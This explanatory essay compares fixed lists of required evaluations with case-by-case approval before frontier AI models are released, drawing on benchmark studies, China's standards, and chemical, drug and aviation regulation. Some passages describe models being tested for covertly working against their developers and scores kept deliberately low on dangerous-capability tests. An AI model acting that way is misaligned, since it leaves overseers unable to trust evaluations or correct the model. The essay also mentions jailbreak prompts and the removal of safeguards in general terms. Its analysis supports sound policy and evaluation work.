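# Safety evaluations required before the release of frontier AI models: fixed lists or case-by-case approval

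## What a pre-release safety evaluation requirement consists of

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Laws usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them and the size of the company that developed them. Some of their capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or explaining laboratory procedures, are useful to most people who ask for them but dangerous in the hands of a few. A pre-release evaluation tests or studies a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before anyone outside the developer can use the model. Developers already run such evaluations voluntarily, and governments are now deciding whether to require them and in what form.

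Pre-release evaluation requirements range from fixed lists to case-by-case approval. Under a fixed list, the law names in advance the evaluations that every covered model must undergo. It may also set a pass mark, and a model that misses it faces further safeguards, delay or refusal. Under case-by-case approval, a reviewer decides for each model whether the evidence as a whole justifies release, and may ask for tests that are not on any predetermined list. Case-by-case approval is always a release gate, a rule that holds a model back until it meets a condition or someone consents. A fixed list can also be a gate, or it can require only testing and reporting.

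### The six parts of a requirement

Any requirement has to settle which models it covers, which risks it addresses, which evaluations must take place, what result counts as bad, who judges, and what follows from a bad result. Each of these can be settled in different ways. Suppose a company has trained a model called Larch, which writes software, answers chemistry questions and can operate a computer for hours without supervision. The table shows how a fixed list and case-by-case approval might each treat it.

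| Part | Fixed list | Case-by-case approval |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Every model above a stated amount of training computation. Larch is above it. | Any model that the reviewer thinks may be at the frontier. The reviewer calls Larch in after seeing early results. |
| Risks | Chemical weapons, biological weapons and cyberattacks, as the law lists them. | Whatever looks serious in this model. For Larch, that includes its long unsupervised work. |
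| Evaluations | A named chemistry test, twenty named hacking exercises and one trial with volunteers. | The developer proposes the tests, and the reviewer asks for more where the evidence looks thin. |
| Result that counts | Above 60% on the chemistry test, or more than three hacking exercises solved. | No single number. The reviewer weighs everything together. |
| Who judges | An accredited laboratory does the scoring, and officials check that the file is complete. | Officials, with outside experts if they want them. |
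| What follows | Safeguards that the law prescribes, then a second test. | Approval, approval with conditions, postponement or refusal. |

Larch's developer could read the middle column before training began and know what it would have to show. Under case-by-case approval, it would more likely submit a safety case and then wait for questions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use.

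A requirement can also fix some of the six parts and leave others open. A legislature may fix the risks and leave the tests open, or fix the tests and leave the decision to an official, and most real arrangements are mixtures. One is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 between President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories agree to monitor their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and to put a board committee in charge of oversight. The accord prescribes no single testing method, and the companies are to develop the standards in regular meetings among themselves. Somewhat oddly, they have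 agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before their minimum standards for internal controls are due, according to the timetable in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

An executive order that Trump issued in June 2026 specifies little beyond a time period. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the order provides for a framework under which developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Outsiders cannot tell what officials look for in those 30 days or what would worry them. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. The government could publish a rule on which models face review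 without publishing the tests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points to US export controls, which for decades have set public thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption product, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

### The kinds of evaluation

Evaluations range from automated quizzes to experiments with human volunteers, and the differences affect what a law can sensibly require.

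A capability benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, usually scored automatically, that lets evaluators compare models with one another and over time. One example is WMDP-Chem, whose questions test potentially dangerous knowledge of chemistry but are harmless enough not to trigger a model's safety filters. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) gave it to four models, all since superseded. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70 to 75% of the questions correctly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. Governments have begun to help make such tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI produced with the US government's testing centre to help agencies judge a model's risk.

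Benchmarks cost little to run and are easy to repeat, so they suit a fixed list. But a model that can answer questions about chemistry may not be able to help someone make a weapon. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government's testing institute wrote in its first years, warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. The institute used these tests to identify where slower methods were worth the effort.

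One of those slower methods is expert red-teaming, in which people who know a field well try to get dangerous help out of a model or find its flaws. AISI's experts either took a scenario with steps laid out in advance, such as a specific crime, and checked how far the model would help with each step, or began with a broad goal ("make a lot of money" is the institute's example) and explored what the model could do towards it. Because this takes so much human effort, evaluators usually ran each scenario only once, and it is hard to set a pass mark for a single conversation.

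A human uplift trial measures what people can do with the model that they could not do without it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes an example from biology in its *Issue Brief*. One group of participants gets the model, another gets only web search, and both attempt particular steps of a protocol needed to synthesise a pathogen. The gap between the groups is an estimate of the added risk. Of all the methods, this comes closest to measuring what a legislator would want to know, but it is also among the slowest. The organisers have to find tasks that are harmless in themselves but still provide evidence about misuse, and they cannot run a trial for every field of concern. The method is also not yet settled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a first draft of guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026),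 only on 24 November, with comments open until late February.

Simulated network attacks test whether a model can break into computers by itself, and are usually built from capture-the-flag exercises. Evaluators hide a "flag" in a target system and give the model a set of software tools and a procedure for recovering from its errors. The model succeeds if it retrieves the flag. AISI found that a model's performance could vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a low score in one area was no evidence of safety in the others. A law that named a single exercise would therefore test very little. AISI had not decided whether to build more of these narrow exercises or move to larger, more realistic tasks.

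Tests of a model's own conduct look for harm that no user has asked for. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the private evaluator Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would detect it. In Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor says there is no standard process yet for testing how safely AI agents, models that carry out many-step tasks, act even on a task as simple as booking a flight. The final booking may look correct although the agent made a serious mistake on the way, and an evaluator who checks only the booking will miss it.

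The remaining kind, a test of safeguards, measures how well the protections around a model hold. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes general tests from tests in one field. A general test might use "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to get past all of the model's protections at once. A test in biology might check whether the protections stop the model from giving information that would help someone create a new pathogen.

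Evaluators need not run every test on every model. In a pilot scheme, AISI began with much the same automated tests for each model, which took one to two weeks including the report. Staff then judged how far to go. If the results were concerning or surprising, they spent another week or two on manual work and some red-teaming. After a large jump in capability, they could go on to several weeks of full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift trial. This approach could miss a dangerous model that looks ordinary in the first round, and AISI listed how often that would happen as an open question.

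### Testing before and after safeguards

A developer usually trains a model to be capable and helpful first, then adds protections such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. Evaluators can test the model before or after these protections are added, and the two tests measure different things.

A test run before safeguards are applied is meant to find the upper limit of what the model can do. It depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out the model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. The result matters even if the public will never use the unprotected model, because safeguards can fail. A user may find a jailbreak, someone may retrain the model to remove its refusals, or a thief may copy the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. A test run after safeguards are applied shows what an ordinary or a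 determined user can get from the released product.

Bowen and colleagues show that testing only a model's knowledge, or only its compliance with harmful requests, misses important differences between models. They rewrote the questions from the WMDP-Chem knowledge test as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied. GPT-4o complied with half of the requests, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with fewer than 15%. Yet o1 and GPT-4o had looked alike on the knowledge test. o1 and Gemini had similar compliance rates, but o1 knew a good deal more chemistry and would be the more dangerous of the two if its safeguards broke.

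The study is only a demonstration. The researchers had no access to the models without their safeguards, so they had to use questions too mild to trigger a refusal. They also call their cut-offs, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, arbitrary. Lowering the knowledge cut-off to 50% would have moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the high-capability group.

A requirement to "evaluate the model" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which version to test and when to repeat the tests. Outside evaluators can do only half of the testing unless the developer gives them the version without protections. The Frontier Model Forum recommends retesting safeguards whenever the developer trains the model further, changes the protections, adds a new tool or builds the model into a larger system. Several of these changes commonly happen after release.

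### Who does the testing now

As of early December 2026, no US federal law required anyone to evaluate a frontier model before its release. The June order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, as MeriTalk notes, and the bills that would require evaluation had not passed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, regard three of those bills as serious.

Developers do much of the testing themselves, under safety frameworks that they write, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The core of such a framework is a commitment to apply stated safeguards or hold a model back if it reaches a stated capability threshold. The system card for o1, the test report that OpenAI published with the model in December 2024, gives a simple example. OpenAI rated the model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories,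 and its rule at the time allowed release only if no rating was above medium after safeguards. OpenAI rated o1 medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for cybersecurity and for autonomy, so it could release the model.

That example has all six parts of a requirement, but OpenAI set every one of them and can change them. It revised the framework in 2025. Reporting has also been uneven. Bowen and colleagues reviewed published documents and found that OpenAI had reported tests of o1 both before and after safeguards were applied, Anthropic had reported only tests before safeguards for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google had reported only tests after safeguards for Gemini 1.5. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for its R1 model.

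Two government bodies also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has built up a testing team since November 2023 and works with companies to examine models before release. Its first evaluations covered chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards. AISI did not consider itself a certifier because it thought the science was too new for anyone to vouch that a system was safe. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older abbreviation is still in use. Its annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's. The Associated Press reports that it has no permanent leader and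 has stopped publishing its research.

Private evaluators work by agreement with the developer, which for now decides how much they see and can dispense with them. In November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators that would work inside the company. ITPro reports that METR will look at monitoring and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to the same report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the arrangement falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry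 it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

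## The case for a fixed list of required evaluations

A fixed list tells a developer which tests its model will face, so it can book testers, build safeguards during training and set a launch date. Under case-by-case approval, it learns what the reviewer wants only after paying for training. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, thinks early government review becomes risky when it lacks statutory limits, clear standards, timelines and appeal rights. He wants Congress to define which models and risks the review covers. This is less than a full list of tests, but the reasoning is the same. He also quotes IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks".

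Supporters also want rivals to receive equal treatment. Frontier developers compete closely, and a two-month delay for one can greatly benefit another. If a reviewer requires an uplift trial from one company but accepts only automated tests from its competitor, the first company will suspect favouritism and may be right. With a published list, it can at least show that the competitor skipped a required test.

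A list would also make results comparable, which they often are not today. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that developers did not share a vocabulary. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often that version refused. Meta said it ran some of its cybersecurity tests "without guardrails", yet the models still refused requests. Meta's public account of its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on Llama 3.1 was a single sentence reporting no "meaningful uplift". Readers cannot compare that sentence with another company's results, or with Meta's own results a year later. The paper therefore calls for standard methods and mandatory disclosure to approved government bodies.

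The remaining arguments concern enforcement. If the law names the tests and developers must publish the scores, a journalist, a rival or a weak regulator can check whether a company has complied. CAISI, with its small budget, would struggle to scrutinize a long safety case written by a company with far more specialists. It could much more easily confirm that a file contains six test reports and that one shows a score above the limit.

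Even Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), who prefer a looser approach, agree in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than broad principles. They recommend starting mainly with principles and moving towards rules over time, because rules can quickly become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes. But they say that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if the assumptions behind their recommendation are wrong. Two of those assumptions are open to dispute: that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. A regulator that lacks the expertise to write a good list may also lack the expertise to notice what is missing from a company's argument.

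### Rules, standards and the number of releases

The best-known economic analysis of this choice is *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow. Kaplow distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. "Do not drive above 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard. The law's level of detail is a separate question, since a rule can be crude and an official applying a standard can draw very fine distinctions.

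Rules cost more to write, because somebody has to work out the answers in advance. Standards cost more to apply, because somebody has to work out the answer each time. Suppose a rule costs R to write and r for each use, while a standard costs almost nothing to write and s for each use. After n uses, the rule has cost R + rn and the standard sn. The rule is cheaper when

n > R / (s − r)

These numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. Suppose that writing and maintaining a list of evaluations costs 20 million dollars a year, applying it to one model costs 1 million, and a case-by-case review of one model costs 3 million. The list saves 2 million per model, so it is cheaper overall when there are more than ten releases a year. With twenty releases, the list costs 40 million dollars in total, compared with 60 million for case-by-case review. With six releases, case-by-case review is cheaper,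 at 18 million compared with 26 million for the list.

Fixed rules can affect behaviour as well as administrative costs. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can learn what it requires of them more easily than they can predict how an official would apply a standard. For a frontier developer, this would mean building safeguards against the listed risks early in training, when changes are easier to make.

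The formula gives weaker support to a list for frontier models than to a speed limit, which applies to millions of drivers, because few companies develop frontier models. If six developers each released two models a year, the twelve releases would be barely past the break-even point in the example, and the list would save 4 million dollars. CAISI's workload suggests a similar scale. According to Carvao, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations in all by May 2026, and some models may well account for more than one of them.

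The list costs more if it has to be rewritten often. The figure of 20 million dollars assumed one edition a year, but models can outgrow a benchmark within months. If officials had to replace the list twice a year at the same price each time, R would double and the break-even point would rise to twenty releases. The twelve releases would then cost 52 million dollars under the list and 36 million under case-by-case review. Case-by-case review may also get cheaper with practice, since reviewers can reuse the reasoning from earlier decisions. If s fell from 3 million dollars to 2 million, the break-even point would be twenty releases even with only one edition a year.

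No government would choose a system for frontier AI just to save 10 or 20 million dollars, because one wrongly released model could cost far more, and the formula leaves out the cost of mistakes. The formula does explain why a list that works for a large, slow-moving industry may be poor value for a small, fast-moving one. Supporters therefore have to rely on a list's other advantages, particularly equal treatment and ease of enforcement.

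### China's requirements for generative AI services

A large number of cases favours a fixed rule, and China has that many. Companies had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, by the end of 2025, and the regulator added 48 services in March 2026 alone, according to China Briefing (2026). China's 2023 measures require a security assessment and a filing for any service offered to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people.

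Two documents from the technical committee TC260 set out what the assessment contains. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003, came first. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps most of the first document's numbers and adds detailed instructions for assessors. Together they are the fullest working example of a fixed list for AI models.

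Both documents name 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism, pornography, and false and harmful information. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or occupation. Five are commercial, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern the rights of other people, including their health, reputation and privacy. The last two, inaccurate content and unhelpful content, apply to sensitive services such as medical information.

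Providers write their own test questions, but the 2025 standard sets how many they need. The main question bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. Providers also need 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so that a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss all sensitive subjects. Providers should update the banks at least once a month. The table gives the standard's sampling rules and pass marks.

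| What the assessor examines | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% show none of the 31 risks |
| Answers to risky questions, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% show none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | It refuses no more than 5% |
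| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

Under the 2024 document, the provider can carry out the assessment itself or hire another organisation. It records a result for every provision, attaches its evidence and submits the report when it files with the regulator. If the provider does the assessment itself, its legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the legal part of that assessment must all sign the report. A provider that departs from a provision can show, with proof, that it has achieved the same safety effect by other means, or describe how it plans to comply later. A report can therefore conclude that the provider only partly meets the requirements. The document does not specify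 what the regulator should do in that case, so even this very detailed list leaves some judgement to officials.

The 2025 standard is formally a recommendation, as the "T" in its number indicates, but China Briefing explains that regulators often use such standards to judge compliance with binding law. Complying seems to be cheap, as intermediaries reportedly charge between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about 2,000 to 11,000 dollars) to help with one filing. However, companies don't have to publish their question banks or scores, so China's version lacks the outside checking that supporters of lists value. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated both documents, also questions how enforceable the stricter parts of the 2025 standard are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

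Because the 90% pass mark applies to the sample as a whole, a model could pass despite failing every question about one risk. A provider with 2,000 questions may devote only 50 to a given risk, and a model that failed all 50 but answered the rest acceptably would score 97.5%. That may be tolerable for offensive or inaccurate text but not for help with a biological weapon, so a frontier list would need a separate pass mark for each serious risk.

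That problem does not yet arise in China, because the list includes no test for dangerous capabilities. The 2024 document told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. It set no questions, samples or pass marks for these risks, and the 2025 standard dropped the passage. The required tests examine a model's answers and refusals, not its knowledge of chemistry or its ability to break into a network. A highly capable model that refuses harmful requests would pass, even though someone who removed its safeguards could use it to cause serious harm.

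China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released by TC260 in September 2025, added loss of control to the risks the committee identifies and recommended setting up an AI safety assessment system. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the science of measuring these risks is still immature, in China and elsewhere. Tests for forbidden speech were easier to write than tests for these risks, and they served an older political priority.

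In 2026 the authorities appear to have added to the standard rather than revised it. In June the Standardization Administration of China commissioned a mandatory standard on the security of AI agents and allowed 18 months to write it, so it would be finished around the end of 2027. That is a normal time for writing a standard, but frontier developers may release several generations of models in that time. In July TC260 published a draft method for sorting AI applications into five levels of risk, partly by how capable and autonomous they are.

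### Chemicals with and without a list

Chemical regulation shows what companies may do when the law does not specify which tests to run. The European Union and the United States both want to know whether a new chemical is dangerous, but they ask for evidence in different ways.

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, uses a list of required data. Under an article titled "No data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it before selling it. The required data increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. At the lowest level, the standard requirements include data on whether the substance causes mutations in bacteria and whether it harms water fleas. Higher levels add longer animal studies, including studies of effects on reproduction.

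American law requires no minimum set of tests for new chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical and submit any relevant data it already has. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that by the EPA's own estimate, most notices contained no test data and only about 15% contained health or safety test data. EPA scientists filled the gaps largely by comparing each new chemical with others of similar structure.

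The figure is old, and Congress strengthened the law in 2016. The EPA must now reach a finding on each new chemical before production begins, and it must restrict the chemical or order more testing when it lacks the information to judge. But Congress did not add a minimum set of tests, so the agency starts from whatever the company has sent and has to justify asking for more.

The American companies had reasons not to test even if they had nothing to hide. Testing costs money, many new chemicals never sell in quantity, and a company that tests voluntarily may find something it then has to disclose. AI developers have the same incentives. Bowen and colleagues found no safety evaluations in DeepSeek's model card for its V3 model, which is roughly what one would expect from the chemical notices.

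Under REACH, however, registrants can sometimes replace a listed test with data on a similar substance, and the European Chemicals Agency has often had to ask companies for required information missing from their files. Toxicologists also had decades to agree on how to run the tests, and the list applies to more than 20,000 substances. Frontier AI has no such settled methods and far fewer models to test. The comparison still supports a modest case for a fixed list, because a legal minimum makes many companies produce evidence they otherwise would not, although it does not ensure that the evidence is good.

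### Training to the test

The main objection to a fixed list is that developers will train their models to pass it. A developer that knows the questions can include them in training, which will raise the score even if the model is no safer.

China's standard comes close to encouraging providers to train on the test questions. One measure it suggests for training is a bank of questions that draw out risky answers, which the provider can use to "optimize the model" before testing it again. This is sensible, since safety training is meant to change how a model answers such questions. But the standard doesn't require the provider to keep the training questions separate from the assessment questions. A model that has learned 2,000 particular answers could therefore get the same score as one that has learned a general lesson about a risk.

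Developers want high scores on most benchmarks, but they have an incentive to score low on tests of dangerous capabilities, where a high score brings safeguards, delay or refusal. A developer could train its model to fail a known chemistry test while leaving most of its knowledge of chemistry intact. It could also simply make little effort to draw out the model's best performance. If the law specifies the questions but doesn't require that effort, the developer can comply in full and still report a misleadingly low score.

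Supporters reply that the law can fix the test without publishing the questions. In school examinations, pupils know the subjects, the length of the paper and the pass mark, but they see the questions only on the day. An AI law could likewise specify the risk, the type of test, the number of questions and the pass mark, while a testing body kept a large secret bank of questions, drew a fresh sample for each model and retired questions after use. As De Mooy noted, US export controls already combine public thresholds with classified assessment methods. China has adopted part of this approach, with random samples and monthly updates, but the provider being tested writes and keeps the bank, so it knows the questions.

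Keeping the questions secret and changing them each year is a good solution for benchmarks, but it loses some of the advantages of a fixed list. The public cannot inspect secret questions, although the testing body could publish them after retiring them. Scores from different years become harder to compare unless each test repeats some of the previous year's questions, which are the ones most likely to leak. A frontier model usually runs on its developer's own computers, so the developer could record the questions as they arrived. The testing body would therefore have to retire every question after one use or insist on running the model somewhere the developer could not watch.

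Fresh questions also cost money. If they added 10 million dollars a year to the cost of the illustrative list above, the break-even point would rise from ten releases to fifteen.

Slower evaluations are harder to rotate. A testing body can write another hundred chemistry questions in a few weeks, but a human uplift trial needs newly designed tasks and new volunteers each time. Even with rotation, developers would know the form of every test. A company that expects short, self-contained hacking exercises can tune its model on thousands of similar ones without seeing any of the secret questions, and the score would then be a worse measure of how the model behaves in a real network.

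## The case for open-ended approval, model by model

Supporters of case-by-case approval doubt that better tests would solve this problem. Scores measure a model, but the government has to decide whether to allow a release, and that also depends on the safeguards, who gets access and whether the developer could withdraw the model. No single limit on scores would therefore suit every release. Suppose Larch, the invented model described earlier, solves four of the twenty hacking exercises, one more than the list allows. Offering it only to hospital security teams for the first three months might make the public safer, but if the developer plans to publish the weights, even three solved exercises might be too many.

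Sexton (2026) argues for open-ended approval in *Check Before Launch*, a paper for Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington. He wants a mandatory, independent evaluation of each new frontier model to answer one question: "Is this model safe to release?" A model that fails would stay off the market. Several features of his plan would be hard to write into a list. The companies that defend critical infrastructure would get a new model before the public does, and decisions to block a model would expire or be reversible. Reviewers would also consult the intelligence agencies, and a published list cannot include threats that only those agencies know about.

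Sexton argues that this would not give the government a new veto, because it already has one. He points to June 2026, when the government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 after a report of a single jailbreak. He also compares AI models to cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which he says the United States vets before they reach the public. The comparison with cars works against his case, because American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which is much closer to a fixed list than to approval.

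Open-ended approval also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which matters because evidence about a model is often ambiguous. Suppose evaluators ask Larch 30 times to break into a realistic network and it fails every time. Its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, since a model with that rate would fail 30 independent attempts about one time in twenty. If the law requires only those 30 attempts, the developer may release Larch. A reviewer with the power to withhold approval can ask for a different kind of evidence, or for 300 attempts, which would lower the upper limit to about 1% if Larch failed them all. Supporters think the developer should bear this burden because it knows the model best and profits from the release, while other people would suffer most of the harm.

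Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so a reviewer has to decide how much doubt to accept. Sexton concedes that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". Open-ended approval needs a person or agency whose assessments the public and developers will accept. Its supporters usually look to medicine for a precedent.

### How approval works for drugs

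In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The regulator needs the test results to make an informed decision, and without the possibility of a veto, the firm would have little reason to run the tests well.

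The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs in the United States. Before a company gives a new drug to anyone, it can ask to meet the agency to find out which animal studies and manufacturing data the agency will want. The company then applies to begin human trials, and may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

Next, the company and the FDA discuss which studies would count. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and phases II and III examine safety and effectiveness in patients. Before the expensive phase III trials, the company can ask the FDA for a written agreement on a trial's size, design and measures. The FDA can abandon that agreement only for limited reasons, such as a new safety concern. The company therefore gets some of the certainty of a fixed list, but for one drug at a time.

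The company then submits its trial data, animal studies, manufacturing records and proposed label in one very large application. FDA scientists reanalyse the data, inspectors may visit the factory, and the agency can consult a committee of outside experts. The agency then either approves the drug or sends a letter explaining what is missing. Approval usually comes with conditions. The label limits the uses the company may advertise, and the FDA may restrict who can prescribe the drug or require more studies after it goes on sale.

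The FDA can also withdraw an approval. In 2011 it approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that the company complete a further trial. The trial found no benefit, and the agency withdrew its approval in 2023, four years after the results came out. Companies do not always meet such conditions. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

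According to Carpenter and Ezell, most of the cost of this system comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. Companies test more because the FDA's standard is higher than the one they would set for themselves. They also want to keep the agency's trust, since they earn most from their newest drugs and will soon apply again. Frontier developers might feel this pressure even more strongly, because a new model can make the last one obsolete within months.

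### Where frontier AI departs from the drug model

Carpenter and Ezell argue that frontier AI does not yet fit well with this system's assumptions about the product, the risks and the firm.

The first assumption is that the regulator can identify the product. Patients take the same molecule that the company tested, so reports from thousands of them are all evidence about one drug. An AI model often changes after its release, and businesses other than its developer make some of the changes. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product and whether an incident with one version is evidence about the others. A business that runs a modified version often knows less about the model than the developer does and has less money for tests. An unreleased model could also be dangerous if someone stole and used it, whereas a failed drug usually does no harm on the shelf.

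Approval also depends on tests being able to measure the risks. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have studied liver damage long enough to know how to detect it, how often to expect it and what it leads to. Trials enrol enough patients to estimate its probability. Experts can name some harms from frontier AI but cannot estimate their probability, and there may be other harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, because their designers had not imagined one.

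A fixed list can miss harms because legislators cannot write a test for a harm they have not thought of. Under case-by-case approval, a reviewer can at least decide that good scores are not enough. But without reliable measures of safety, the reviewer has no firm basis for deciding when the evidence is sufficient, and a cautious official could keep asking for more.

Lastly, the regulator has to be able to see what the firm is doing. Drugs are hard to test secretly, because trials involve hospitals, doctors and FDA registration, and hard to sell secretly, because insurers pay only for products they recognise. Banks are even easier to observe, with more than 60,000 government examiners in 2022. An AI developer, by contrast, can run a test on its own computers and tell nobody about a bad result. Embedded evaluators of the kind OpenAI announced in November 2026 may make developers easier to observe,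 but only as far as the company allows. The case for approval is helped by the fact that frontier training needs huge data centres, which few companies can afford. Regulators would therefore have few firms to watch, and the owners of the computers could help to detect an unreported training run.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, though they do not rule it out. American drug regulation also took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the government remove dangerous drugs from sale, but Congress did not require companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it until 1938, or that it worked until 1962. This history gives limited comfort because both later laws came after serious harm. The 1938 law followed the deaths of more than 100 people from Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a poisonous solvent, and the 1962 law followed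 the birth defects caused by thalidomide. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks might leave a society unable to learn from them.

### An approval process modelled on aircraft certification

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes a detailed approval process for AI, based mostly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It would apply to any model whose planned training computation exceeds a high threshold.

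The developer would need permission to begin training. It would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's capabilities would grow and show that agreed safety and security measures were in place. While the regulator monitored the training, the two sides would write a "certification basis", a set of specific requirements for release. The regulator would write the requirements and the developer would plan an experiment to test whether the model met each one. After training, the developer would carry out the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model met every requirement, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating how the developer could release it and which safeguards the developer had to maintain.

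Salvador's process therefore produces a new list for each model, informed by what that model can do. Aircraft certification similarly combines fixed lists with case-by-case approval. The FAA publishes general standards and writes "special conditions" when an aircraft has an unusual feature that the standards don't cover.

Salvador supports the FAA's methods by pointing out that American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That record ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington and 67 people died, though certification was not to blame. Certification did fail with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees and approved the aircraft in 2017 without fully understanding how strongly new software could push its nose down. Two MAX crashes in other countries,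 which Salvador's figure leaves out, killed 346 people. An AI regulator with fewer experts than the companies it oversees would be tempted to delegate in the same way.

Salvador himself lists five obstacles. A developer could use a model internally without permission, the computation threshold might catch harmless models, and the process could slow American innovation. It is also difficult to write requirements that together show a model is ready for release, and to devise reliable experiments for each requirement. Anyone writing a fixed list faces these last two difficulties too.

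### Safety cases

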